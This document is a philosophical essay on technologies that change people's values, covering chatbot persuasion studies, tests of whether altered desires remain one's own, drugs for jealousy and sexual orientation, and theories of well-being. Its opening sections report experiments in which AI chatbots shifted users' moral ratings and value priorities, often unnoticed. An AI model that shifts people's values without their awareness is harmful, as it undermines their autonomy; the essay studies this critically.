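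After two weeks, long enough for participants to forget their earlier ratings, the high control ratings had fallen significantly, although nobody had argued about those cases. The persuaded ratings had stayed where the chatbot left them. Teng and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that persuasion lasted, but it also means that the control ratings were moving closer to the persuaded ones. They don't report whether persuaded ratings moved further from first to last than control ratings that started on the same side of the scale, which would settle the question. Their claim that the effect grew stronger has even less support, because they found no significant difference between the ratings after the chat and those two weeks later.

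The paper also contains an arithmetical mistake. For the main comparison it gives a test statistic of t(50) = 3.514 and an effect size, d, of 0.181. When researchers compare 51 people with themselves, they can get d by dividing t by the square root of 51, which gives 0.49. Another common formula gives a larger figure, so the mistake undersells the immediate result. (A different effect size is 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the results.)

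Experimenters can avoid the problem of drift by randomly choosing which side the AI argues for. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) randomly showed people ChatGPT advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five, and people's judgements tended to follow the advice. This makes it more plausible that AI can change a person's judgement, but it doesn't show how long the change lasts.

Even a lasting change in these ratings would not amount to a change in moral values. Teng's chatbot had instructions to bring up things like the pressure on the wrongdoer or the people he had harmed. A participant who hears that the manager was under pressure can judge him less harshly while valuing fairness as much as before. The chats also had little consistent effect on how much punishment participants thought the wrongdoers deserved, which would be surprising if their underlying standards had changed.

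### Priorities among values

Psychologists often measure people's priorities with a scale by Shalom Schwartz, who arranges nineteen basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together, while opposite values conflict. The values form four groups: openness to change (such as independence and novelty), self-enhancement (achievement and power), conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and self-transcendence (care for other people and for nature). Schwartz calls the first two groups personal focus and the other two social focus.

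His questionnaire describes what matters to each of 57 people, and respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Researchers then subtract each respondent's average rating from each of their ratings, because someone who answers 5 to everything has the same priorities as someone who answers 3 to everything.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, split the questionnaire into three short versions, so that they could measure the same people three times without repeating a question. They combined the groups into one score, weighting each by its number of questions:

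personal focus score = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

A hypothetical respondent who averages 4.5 on openness, 3.5 on self-enhancement, 4 on conservation and 5 on self-transcendence would score 4.07 minus 4.5, or −0.43, which is a slight lean towards social focus. If her self-enhancement average rose by one point and nothing else changed, her score would rise to zero.

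The 200 participants, all U.S. adults, read three real dilemmas from people seeking advice. One person had to choose between taking a better job in another city and staying where their partner was happy. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then filled in a version of the questionnaire. Before advising on the second dilemma, three quarters of the participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The AI had instructions to help them think without recommending anything or advocating any value. The rest instead read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

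People who had chatted with an AI moved towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than those who had read the summary, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The shift was similar for all three AI systems and came mostly from higher scores on self-enhancement. Participants' ratings of how much they cared about others hardly fell. Everyone handled the third dilemma without AI, which took about six minutes, and afterwards the difference between the groups had almost disappeared.

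This is better evidence than Teng's that a conversation can affect values themselves, because the questionnaire measures what matters to people in general. It also shows how briefly the effect can last. Rahman and colleagues point out that even a few minutes may be enough to influence a decision, since people often consult a chatbot while making one. However, they did not score which side participants' advice favoured, so nobody knows whether the shift led anyone to recommend the better job.

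The cause is also unclear. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the AI systems pass on an individualism they absorbed from Western sources, but they tested only Americans and didn't trace the shift to anything the systems wrote. Those who chatted also spent nearly four minutes longer on the task than those who read. No group talked the dilemma over with a person, so a friend who asked them what they wanted might have had the same effect.

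### Whom people want to confide in

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer. Working with OpenAI, they assigned participants to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose to talk to AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. They could choose both.

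Among all 981 people analysed, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. The changes were larger among those assigned personal topics to discuss, with the share choosing AI rising from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent and the share choosing a human falling from 82.6 to 72.3 per cent. Among those assigned impersonal topics, neither share changed by more than two percentage points.

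Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how a month without one would have affected them. But the impersonal group makes it unlikely that the result came from the passing of a month or from getting used to ChatGPT. Dropout is a bigger worry, since 2,539 people had enrolled and those who kept up daily chats for a month may have been unusually open to them.

A new belief about AI could explain much of this new preference. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues had people spend five minutes sharing an emotional experience with either an AI system or a human stranger. Those who got the AI found it more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected, including those who had asked for a human. Afterwards, 70 per cent of them chose AI for their next such conversation, compared with 46 per cent of those who got the stranger. A woman who learns that a chatbot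 answers kindly at two in the morning may start confiding in it while valuing her friends as much as before.

Her friendships may still suffer if she tells her friends less. Fang and colleagues (2025), reporting on the same OpenAI trial, found that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and saw less of other people. Heavy use might cause loneliness, or lonely people might chat more. If heavy use draws people away from their friends, it could eventually weaken values that those friends help them maintain.

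### Awareness, repetition and conduct

People seem to be bad at noticing this kind of influence. Most participants in the study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not realise that the writing assistant was biased or that their views had moved, and warning them made little difference. The writers in *Reactive Writers* felt in full control because they could always edit the text. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, people's ratings of the AI did not predict how far their priorities shifted.

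Teng and colleagues also claim that their participants were unaware, but their evidence is indirect. Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that talked about pets. That doesn't reveal whether they suspected it of trying to change their minds, which a direct question might have done. (Whether influence can be legitimate when people don't notice it is a separate question.)

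How long a change lasts seems to depend on what has changed. Belief in conspiracy theories stayed lower for two months, perhaps because people remembered the counter-evidence. The shift in priorities disappeared within minutes, with nothing in the meantime to reinforce it. But Rahman and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment, without AI, in which a 30-minute exercise designed to make people value helping others still had an effect four weeks later. An AI system could presumably lead someone through a similar exercise, every day if the person wanted.

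Nobody knows what daily repetition would do. A shift produced in ten minutes might build up over hundreds of conversations, or people might get used to the AI and stop being influenced by it. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes controlled trials that lasted three to twelve weeks, and ChatGPT has been available for less than four years. A value held since childhood could take longer than that to change.

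Researchers have also rarely measured how people behave. In the best example, Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. But a single gift may show only that someone found an appeal moving that day. None of the experiments discussed here tested whether people who became more lenient about nepotism later hired a relative, or whether those who scored higher on self-enhancement took the job in another city.

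To detect a change in lasting values, a study would have to assign people at random to different kinds of AI conversation, follow them for years, and check what they did as well as what they said. A group that used no AI would be hard to include, because few people would agree to give up chatbots for that long, and their friends and colleagues would go on using them.

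## When a changed desire is still the person's own

A long enough study might one day show that conversations with AI had permanently changed a woman's values, but not whether the new values were really hers. A value change is legitimate when it happens in a way that gives the new values authority, so that other people should take them as seriously as the old ones. Philosophers have proposed several tests of legitimacy, which often give different results for the same person.

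Four hypothetical women are equally free of jealousy. Maria asked a clinic for a drug that removed hers. Joan's husband secretly put the same drug in her coffee. Priya worked on her jealousy for two years, with help from books, a therapist and her husband. Lucy grew up in a commune where nobody minded who slept with whom, and was never very jealous. All four are now glad of it. Most people would say something went wrong in Joan's case but not in Priya's, and would be less sure about Maria and Lucy.

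### Endorsement afterwards

One test is to ask the person, after the change, whether she is glad to have the new desire. This fits Frankfurt's view that a motive is a person's own when it is the one she wants to be moved by. He thought it made no difference how her motive came to match the one she wanted. People often judge upbringing this way. A boy whose parents made him practise the piano may thank them at thirty, and his thanks seem enough to show that his desire to play is his own.

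All four women pass, including Joan, which is a problem for the test. If the drug also made people approve of having taken it, everyone who took it would pass. Even without that effect, the drug removed the feeling that might have led Joan to object.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn this test into a rule for AI systems that influence people:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events between the person and the system, θ_T is what she prefers at the end, and D is how dissatisfied she is when she looks back on τ with those final preferences. The system has to keep D at or below a tolerance, ε. If ε is 2, an honest system that left someone with mixed feelings might score 3 and break the rule, while one that quietly taught her to love the outcome would score 0 and pass. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, and in a case like Joan's, most of the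 protection would have to come from those limits. They also point out that the result depends on when the person is asked. Joan might be glad after a month and furious after a year, when she finds out about the coffee.

### A history without bypassing

Joan would be angry about how she changed, and some philosophers think she would be right to focus on that. Alfred Mele, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), imagined two equally gifted philosophers. Ann works day and night because she has come, over many years, to value philosophy above everything else. Beth likes philosophy but has other interests, until her dean, who wants more publications, hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values. Beth wakes up delighted with her new priorities. She and Ann now care about the same things and approve of themselves equally, so we can't tell them apart by their present states of mind. Mele concludes that their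 histories must matter to whether their values are their own.

Roughly, he denies that a value is someone's own if it bypassed her capacity to control her own mind, she can't now get rid of it, she didn't arrange the bypassing herself, and nothing else she cared about supports it. Joan's new outlook probably meets all four conditions. Maria's doesn't, because she arranged the treatment. John Christman proposed a different historical test in 1991. He asked whether the person would have resisted the process if she had been attending to it with clear judgement. Joan presumably would have, and Priya was attending all along.

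Nobody chooses their first values, so Lucy's case is hard to judge. Her parents shaped her before she could evaluate anything, so at first she had hardly any capacity for them to bypass, and she seems to pass Mele's test as worded. But a girl whose parents gave her the clinic's drug at age two might pass for the same reason. A defender of the test could reply that a childhood value is the person's own if she grows up able to question the values her parents gave her. This reply is sensible, but it shifts the focus from where a value came from to whether she can still revise it.

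Christman's test has a different problem with Lucy. She would look back on her upbringing with approval, but by standards the commune taught her. A woman whose parents taught her that jealousy is shameful might approve of her own upbringing just as warmly. Christman requires that nothing distort the reflection, but someone then has to decide whether a commune without visitors, or a strict religious school, counts as a distortion, which was the original dispute.

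### Consent beforehand

Maria agreed to her treatment and Joan didn't, so a test of prior consent distinguishes their cases. But Maria may not have been able to know enough about what she was agreeing to. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences change people so much that they can't know beforehand what life will be like afterwards, or what they will then care about. Her examples include having a first child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire. Maria could read the trial results, but she couldn't learn from them what it would be like to love her husband without any fear of losing him.

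People consent to things they can't fully foresee, such as marriage, and their consent is generally considered valid. Consent gives someone else permission to go ahead and means accepting some risk, but it does less to make the result one's own. If the treatment also left Maria indifferent to whether her husband was ill, few people would call that indifference her own just because she had signed a consent form.

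Some people would want to give consent precisely in order to overrule their later selves. A married man who is falling for a colleague might take a drug to stop himself, as Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast. *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy* (2025) discusses drugs of this kind, and concedes that much work in the field is speculative. Ulysses still wanted to go to the Sirens, so he could complain about the ropes. The drug would remove the complaint along with the love, and the man's later satisfaction couldn't show that he had been right to take it. (The Dutch patient who chose to live with his stimulator on went further, since he gave up his competence to decide at all.)

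Consent can also go wrong when the change is gradual. Suppose Maria takes a tenth of the treatment each year for ten years, and agrees each time. When she signs in the tenth year, she has already lost nine tenths of her jealousy and sees little left to protect. If the clinic had shown her the final result in the first year, she might have refused.

### Taking part in the change

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, asks what the person can do while the change is happening. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) makes the wider argument that human values are malleable, that only some ways of changing them are legitimate, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence those changes. The designers of these systems can therefore go wrong by changing people's values illegitimately or by stopping people from changing their own values legitimately, for instance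 with a system that learns someone's tastes at twenty and never offers her anything else. Ammann calls this the value change problem.

On her account, a change is legitimate to the degree that the person determined it herself and could slow, stop or redirect it. She compares three people who come to love jazz. A listener suspects he is missing something his friend hears in the music, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he hears it too. (The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration, which means acting on a dim sense of a value one can't yet fully appreciate.) A cult member learns to love jazz because the cult venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its recruits. A viewer watches the jazz videos that a recommendation system keeps offering and becomes obsessed within weeks.

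Ammann regards the listener's change as legitimate and the cult member's as illegitimate. The viewer's falls between the two. Nobody forced him to watch, but he didn't set out to love jazz, and the system was built to make money for its owner and may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

Priya does best on this test, because she could have dropped the therapist or decided that some jealousy was worth keeping. Joan does worst. Maria chose to start, but she couldn't influence the change after her single dose, so a daily pill that she could stop taking would have been better. Lucy had little say as a child and more once she was old enough to leave the commune. Ammann allows for degrees, which suits these cases better than a yes or no.

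But people often value changes in their desires that they couldn't steer. A newborn can change its parents' priorities within a day, and grief or a religious conversion can do the same. Ammann could answer that no other person controlled those changes. That answer would make the absence of a manipulator, rather than the person's ability to steer, the main reason the changes are acceptable.

Her test also works best if the person doing the steering stays the same. In the ten-year course of treatment, Maria could stop every year, but each dose leaves her with less reason to. People can also feel that they are steering when they aren't, as the writers who built on an AI system's suggestions seem to have done. Ammann offers her account as a starting point and says that self-determination doesn't cover everything that matters.

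### Brains and arguments

Joan's husband might not have treated her any better by talking her out of her jealousy with clever lies, even though her case looks especially bad because the drug acted directly on her brain.

Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued in *Crimes Against Minds* (2014) that it matters how a mind is changed. An argument or an advertisement reaches people through their senses, and they can doubt it, ignore it or walk away, whereas a drug or an electric current bypasses anything they could use to resist it. They want the law to recognise a right to mental self-determination and to punish serious direct interference without consent. They would leave most persuasion legal, partly because other people have a right to speak.

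Neil Levy had argued for something close to the opposite in *Neuroethics* (2007). Under the weaker form of his parity principle, any reason to object to changing someone's brain counts equally against changing their surroundings, wherever the same reason applies. If a man with a failing memory writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook, someone who secretly rewrites it does him much the same wrong as someone who tampers with his memory. Levy also defended a stronger form, on which the notebook is literally part of the man's mind, but the weaker form doesn't need that claim.

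Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer (2015) took a position in between. They argued that the distinction between direct and indirect methods matters only because it roughly matches the distinction between methods that require a person's active effort and methods that the person receives passively. They held that passive methods can be acceptable with safeguards, but are more likely than active ones to undermine autonomy and disrupt a person's sense of who they are.

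The evidence on drugs and chatbots gives some support to Focquaert and Schermer. The drinkers in Klausen's semaglutide trial had asked for help and were working on the problem in therapy, whereas most users of the biased writing assistant didn't notice that its words had changed their opinions. If taking part in the change is what matters, the drinkers have a stronger claim that their new desires are their own. Direct methods such as drugs still deserve more suspicion in practice, because it is easier for a person to take part in a conversation than in what a drug does to them.

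### Sour grapes

A person can take a full part in changing herself and still be making the best of a bad situation. In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian theorist Jon Elster used the fox to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to a narrow set of options. The fox's desire changes without his choosing or noticing it, because wanting what he can't have is unpleasant.

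Elster contrasted this with deliberate self-change, such as a Stoic's training to want only what is within reach. He also suggested that one sign of an adaptive preference is that it tends to reverse when the options improve. For example, the fox would probably eat the grapes if someone gave them to him.

Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes women in rural India who were malnourished and lacked a reliable supply of clean water, but did not protest until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation as unjust. A government that asked only whether such women were satisfied would not have changed their situation. Nussbaum therefore judges people's lives partly by a list of capabilities, such as bodily health and freedom of movement, that everyone should have whatever they say they want.

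Calling a preference adaptive can easily insult the person who holds it. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), points out that a woman who goes along with an unfair custom may know it is unfair and be bargaining for the best deal open to her. An aid worker who assumes that oppression has damaged her will is not listening to her. Khader reserves the concept for preferences that get in the way of basic flourishing and that a person would probably give up under better conditions, and she wants aid workers to identify these preferences by talking with the people concerned. Donald Bruckner (2009) defended adaptive preferences more broadly. Sensible people constantly adjust their preferences to what they can have, and he argued that the resulting preferences can still give them good reasons to act if they endorse them on reflection.

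Inherited values are open to the charge because a community that offers few ways to live tends to produce people who like the ones it offers. One could apply Elster's sign by widening the options and watching whether people's preferences change. Amish communities come fairly close to this test, because they baptise people only when they are old enough to decide and don't usually formally shun those who leave before baptism. Most stay, but they have usually finished school at about fourteen, and leaving means losing the daily company of nearly everyone they know, so their staying is weaker evidence than it seems that their values are their own. A secular upbringing narrows the options too. A girl who grows up without religion may never find out whether she would have loved a life of prayer, but hardly anyone calls her contentment adaptive.

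The same charge can apply to values that people alter by technology. Suppose Maria had asked for the treatment because her husband wouldn't give up his affairs and she couldn't afford to leave him. Elster would count the change as self-training because she planned it, but she would still be adjusting to a narrow set of options. Elster's sign would also be misleading. If she later came into money, an ordinary adaptive preference would probably reverse and her old anger would return. After a permanent treatment, her contentment would last, and it would look authentic only because the drug had fixed it in place.

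### A drug to change sexual orientation

Some communities condemn a desire so strongly that members who have it desperately want to lose it. *‘Conversion Therapy’ As Degrading Treatment* quotes a definition of conversion therapy that British health bodies agreed in 2017. The definition covers any attempt to change or suppress someone's sexual orientation or gender identity on the assumption that some orientations or identities are better than others. Practitioners have used electric shocks and hormones as well as talk. *Sexual identity or religious freedom* (Bradfield, 2021) calls these practices discredited and links them to depression and suicide.

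No existing drug can change whom a person is attracted to. In *Born this way?*, Vierra and Earp (2015) distinguish current drugs, which dampen all sexual desire, from future ones that might redirect it. Bradfield reports that psychiatrists have already used the current kind, giving psychiatric drugs to ultra-Orthodox Jewish students, at the request of rabbis and parents, to suppress homosexual behaviour.

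Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu (2014) ask in *Brave New Love* what would follow if a safe and effective drug existed. They reject forcing it on children or on anyone unwilling. But they think an adult could be justified in using it if, among other conditions, he consents, the drug serves his higher-order goals, and he has tried or considered other methods. Their main example is a student at a yeshiva, a school for the study of Jewish religious texts, whose attraction to men gets in the way of his spiritual aims.

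Suppose Avi, a 23-year-old yeshiva student, shares his teachers' beliefs and wants a wife and children. Nobody has threatened him, but if he lived openly with a man, he would lose his place at the yeshiva and possibly his family. The tests give different results for him because this pressure can affect him in childhood, when he signs the form, and every day afterwards. Each test counts the pressure at a different time or not at all.

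If Avi takes the drug, he will probably endorse the result. He already resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and the drug would give him the will he wants. On this test, the pressure doesn't matter as long as he ends up satisfied. But he might end up just as satisfied if a good therapist helped him stop condemning himself and he fell in love with a man. Either future would pass the test of later endorsement, so the test can't help him choose.

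Under Mele's test, the drug doesn't stop the changed desire from being Avi's own, because he arranged to take it. But his reason for asking for it may not be his own. If adults frightened him with hell when he was six, and he still can't think about the question calmly, his condemnation of the attraction may be less truly his than the attraction is. If he has studied the arguments, spent time with religious gay men and still believes that the prohibition comes from God, it is much harder to say that the belief isn't his. Christman would ask whether Avi rejects the belief after reviewing how he came to hold it, and Avi may answer that his parents taught him the truth.

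Having no tolerable alternative doesn't by itself invalidate consent. A man with gangrene can validly consent to losing a leg even though he would otherwise die. Avi's alternatives are bad because of what other people would do, and those people could behave differently. That is a reason to blame them, but it doesn't obviously invalidate the consent he gives to a doctor who has put no pressure on him. It would be different if the rabbi had picked the doctor and booked the appointment, and Bradfield requires the treatment provider to be independent of religious organisations.

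Under Ammann's test, what happens in the months after the treatment matters. A daily pill would let Avi stop, notice what came back and reconsider, and Bradfield also wants any such treatment to be reversible. But by then Avi may have a wife who married him because he was taking the pill and a father-in-law who checks that he takes it, which could make it socially impossible to stop even if the drug's effects are reversible.

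Avi's request could also be criticised as sour grapes, since he might drop it if the community dropped its prohibition. But he might say that he wants to obey God whatever his neighbours think, and on Khader's approach somebody should ask him before assuming otherwise. If he has seen another way of living, has an independent doctor and can really stop, it is hard to deny that the change would be his own. Probably few people in his position could meet all three conditions.

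Avi might have a cousin with the same upbringing and the same attraction who asks instead for a drug to remove his guilt. His request goes against what the community wants, which is some evidence that he thought of it himself. But if he has moved to a liberal city where his friends find the guilt embarrassing, he is under pressure to lose it, and he is in much the same position as Avi. Anyone who would still help the cousin and refuse Avi is relying on the view that the condemnation is mistaken and the attraction is not, rather than on how the two requests came about. They may well be right, but Ammann's test of process was meant to avoid judging the values themselves.

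Delmas (2014), in *Three Harms of "Conversion" Therapy*, accepts that someone like Avi might benefit from the drug but still argues that nobody should create it. She thinks the option itself would harm gay people in a society hostile to them. Many people now tolerate homosexuality because they believe gay people cannot help being gay, so once a drug existed, relatives and clergy could press them to convert. Those who refused would have to justify staying as they were. Conversion would become the rational choice for many individuals, although each conversion could leave the people who remained gay more isolated and more stigmatised. Delmas calls this last harm "oppression by choice", a term she takes from the philosopher Ann Cudd.

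Delmas's objection would stand even if Avi passed every test, because it concerns people who never wanted the drug. Earp and colleagues have the opposite worry, that if he were denied the drug, Avi would suffer now for the sake of a change in social norms that may come much later. Delmas holds that the harms to the group far outweigh the benefits to individuals, but she doesn't show how to compare them, and the balance would surely differ between a tolerant city and a hostile village. In later work with Sean Aas, which Bradfield summarises, she accepted that in a society without prejudice such a drug could add to people's freedom. For example, two close heterosexual friends of the same sex might take it to fall in love.

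Bradfield would also allow the treatment for children in rare and urgent cases, when their parents ask for it and nothing else relieves severe distress. The argument is much weaker for children, because a young child has few settled higher-order goals, can't give proper consent, and can't easily stop a treatment that her parents want. Her parents may also have taught her to be distressed in the first place.

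## Whether a person is better off with altered desires

A desire can be a person's own and still make their life worse. Avi could pass every test of legitimacy and then spend forty years in an unhappy marriage, while Joan, whose husband drugged her coffee, might be happier than she had ever been. Whether either is better off depends on what well-being is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it as what is good for a person in itself, not just as a means to something else. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three kinds.

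### Three theories and an easier life

Suppose Tom has spent ten years trying to become a concert cellist and will probably never be good enough. A clinic offers to remove the ambition and make him want to watch football on television instead, which he could do every night.

Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, so they would ask only whether Tom would enjoy himself more. Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he wants. The simplest version of their theory favours the clinic, because Tom would swap a strong desire he can't satisfy for one he can.

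On an objective list theory, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, suggests that the good things might include knowledge and developing one's abilities, and that the bad things might include being deceived or betrayed. By that standard, the exchange would probably leave Tom worse off. It might not if the clinic gave him a more easily satisfied desire for something worthwhile, such as teaching children to play.

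The theories also disagree about jealousy. A treated wife might no longer care whether her husband is faithful, while he has affairs behind her back. If she is happy and has everything she wants, hedonists and simple desire theorists can find nothing wrong with her life. An objective list theorist can say that the betrayal is bad for her anyway, which is close to what the appalled couples believe. But the list depends on the values of whoever writes it, so one might include an exclusive marriage among the good things while another puts jealousy among the bad.

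Parfit ends with a possible compromise, that a good life consists of doing worthwhile things while strongly wanting to do them. Neither part would be worth much without the other. Tom would then gain little from miserable hours with the cello, and not much more from contented hours in front of the television.

### Parfit's addictive drug

The simplest desire theory adds up a person's desires, counting each satisfied desire as a plus and each frustrated one as a minus, in proportion to its strength. Parfit objects to it with an imaginary drug. After one injection, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes painful if it goes unsatisfied for an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug. The injections aren't pleasant or painful either, and the rest of your life goes on as before.

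You would probably prefer not to become an addict, and regret it if you did. But the regret might be much weaker than the craving. Suppose satisfying the craving counts for 8 each day and the regret for −3. Then the drug makes you better off by 5 a day for as long as you live. Parfit finds this implausible, and most people would probably agree.

The theory could avoid this conclusion by ignoring any desire that a person would rather not have, but Parfit shows that this would exclude too many desires. Someone in agony wants the agony to stop, and would rather not be in a state that gives them this desire. If the desire didn't count, the theory would imply that the agony wasn't bad for them.

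Derek Parfit favors a theory of well-being that counts only global preferences, meaning preferences about one's whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. In his example, you are given an addictive drug and wake each morning craving another dose, which is always supplied. You prefer a life without the addiction, and you took the morning cravings into account when you formed that preference, so the theory doesn't count them again. On this theory, the drug makes you worse off.

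Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that counting only global desires solves the problem of the drug example, and doubts that there is a problem to solve. He points out that you could also consider this morning's injection as a whole, so it isn't clear why your desire for it doesn't count as global. He doubts, too, that anyone could want something that strongly, keep wanting it while getting it, and take no pleasure in it. If the injections were pleasant, the drug would be like a harmless morning coffee, and it would be hard to see why the drug was bad for you.

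A laser made the rats keep returning to an electrified rod, though they didn't seem to enjoy the shocks. This gives Parfit some support. But the rats flinched at each shock, so Heathwood could reply that they stopped wanting it once it came.

Even if Parfit is right about this drug, his fix works only because the drug doesn't change your global preference. Suppose a second drug also made you glad to be an addict. You would prefer a life without the addiction before the injection and a life with it afterwards.

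Parfit discusses a milder version of this conflict. He can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and whichever he does, he will be glad he did it. He proposes to judge each evening by the preferences he would have if he chose it. If he would be only mildly glad about the party but very glad about the play, staying home is better. This rule seems sensible for an evening, but under it the makers of the second drug could turn addiction into the better life just by making addicts glad enough.

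Heathwood accepts something close to this. In his example, a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeal to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them and stop missing your old life. You would satisfy far more of your desires than you do now. Heathwood considers judging both lives by the desires you actually have, but then the new life would be better for you if you accepted it and worse if you refused. So he judges each life by the desires you would have in it, and concludes that the new one would be better for you. He would still refuse the offer, and he doesn't think refusing would be irrational.

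*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* defends the opposite view of a similar pill. Taking the pill could be worse for a happy person who prefers to honour their present attachments, even if it raised their lifetime satisfaction. This is most convincing for attachments to particular people. A mother who loves her daughter wants to love that child in particular, so a pill that made her equally devoted to a stranger's child wouldn't give her what she wanted.

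### The experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued against hedonism with another imaginary device in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He described a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would think it was all really happening. Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them. If so, people care about more than the quality of their experiences.

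But people may refuse partly because they prefer whatever they already have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this by asking students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along, and to choose between staying and returning to their real lives. When told nothing about those lives, 46 per cent chose to stay, compared with 87 per cent when told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison. If contact with reality were all that mattered to people, nearly everyone would have left.

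The result weakens Nozick's argument but does not refute it, since about half the students gave up a life they knew for an unknown one simply because it was real. It also suggests some caution in judging the jealousy treatment, because some people who are appalled by it might be just as appalled by a drug that introduced jealousy to a world that had never had it.

The jealousy treatment is much more like Nozick's transformation machine than his experience machine, because it wouldn't deceive anyone about the world. The transformation machine could turn you into whatever kind of person you wanted to be. Nozick thought this would still leave something out, because people want to make a difference to the world as well as to have good experiences and good characters, but a couple who had the treatment could still make a difference.

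### Pearce's case for engineering happiness

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to go much further than curing jealousy and, in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), proposes using genetic engineering and drugs to abolish suffering in all sentient life. People tend to return to their usual mood after good or bad luck, and he would raise it far above what most people now experience.

He argues that natural selection gave people anxiety, envy and low moods because these helped their ancestors leave descendants, whether or not they made anyone's life better. Genes still distribute happiness unfairly, so some people stay cheerful through serious misfortune while others are miserable in comfort. Better wages and medicine can remove many causes of misery, but they can't do much for someone whose brain returns to misery regardless.

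Pearce wants people to go on feeling better or worse as things go well or badly, but within a much higher range. Suppose a woman's days now range from −5 to 5, where 0 is neutral. If a treatment added 10 to each day, they would range from 5 to 15, and she would still rank them in the same order. She could keep her husband, her religion and her ambitions.

So the proposal avoids most of the objections to easy desires. It increases pleasure, which hedonists value, and it needn't replace any of the desires that matter to a desire theorist. An objective list theorist has some reason to like it too, because depression makes it hard to work, learn or look after other people. Habib and colleagues (2019) described a person who resembles Pearce's ideal, a Scottish woman with a rare genetic mutation who felt almost no pain and scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression. Few people would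 want to make her, or any naturally cheerful friend, as anxious as everyone else.

The same woman often burned herself without noticing. Pearce agrees that people need some signal of danger, but he thinks a drop from great happiness to mild happiness could be enough. Nobody knows whether it would be. A wife who felt only mildly happy on the day she discovered an affair would still rank it as her worst day, but she might do less about it than a wife who felt unhappy. She might also think, on reflection, that mild happiness was the wrong response to being betrayed. Pearce's case is much stronger for people who suffer badly than for those whose lives already go well.

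### The earlier self and the later self

Pearce's proposal can leave most desires as they are, but the jealousy treatment can't, so we have to decide whose desires to use when judging whether the person is better off. In *Reasons and Persons*, which also contains the drug case, Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of the man she married as gone.

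If the middle-aged nobleman asks for his land back, his wife may well feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists. Parfit's case makes it natural to treat the earlier self as someone with his own claims. But it doesn't show that the gift is good for the nobleman, who loses a fortune he has come to want. The young man's position also seems strong partly because he is generous. Few people would side with a young miser who had bound himself never to give anything away.

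L. A. Paul doubts that people can foresee what a transformative experience will be like, and she sees a further problem when the experience changes what they care about. Even if a wife could perfectly foresee life without jealousy, her present and later values might rank it differently, and she would need a reason to side with one set. Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover who they would become. If the wife is curious, that could be a good reason to take the treatment, but it wouldn't show whether she would benefit.

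### Pettigrew's weights

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) proposes a compromise that treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves. Each self rates a whole possible life, and the present self chooses for the group by taking a weighted average of the ratings.

Suppose Helen, one of the appalled wives, rates taking the jealousy treatment 2 and declining it 6. If she took it, her later self would rate the treated life 9. If she declined, her later self would rate the untreated life 6, as she does now. Let w be the weight of her present self, and 1 − w the weight of her later self:

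score for taking it = 2w + 9(1 − w)

score for declining = 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6

If Helen's present self has a weight of 0.6 and her treated self 0.4, taking the treatment scores 4.8, so she should decline. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it scores 6.9, so she should take it. The two options score equally when her present self has a weight of 3/7, or about 0.43. Only the selves who exist in a life rate it, so a treated Helen's opinion of the untreated life doesn't count.

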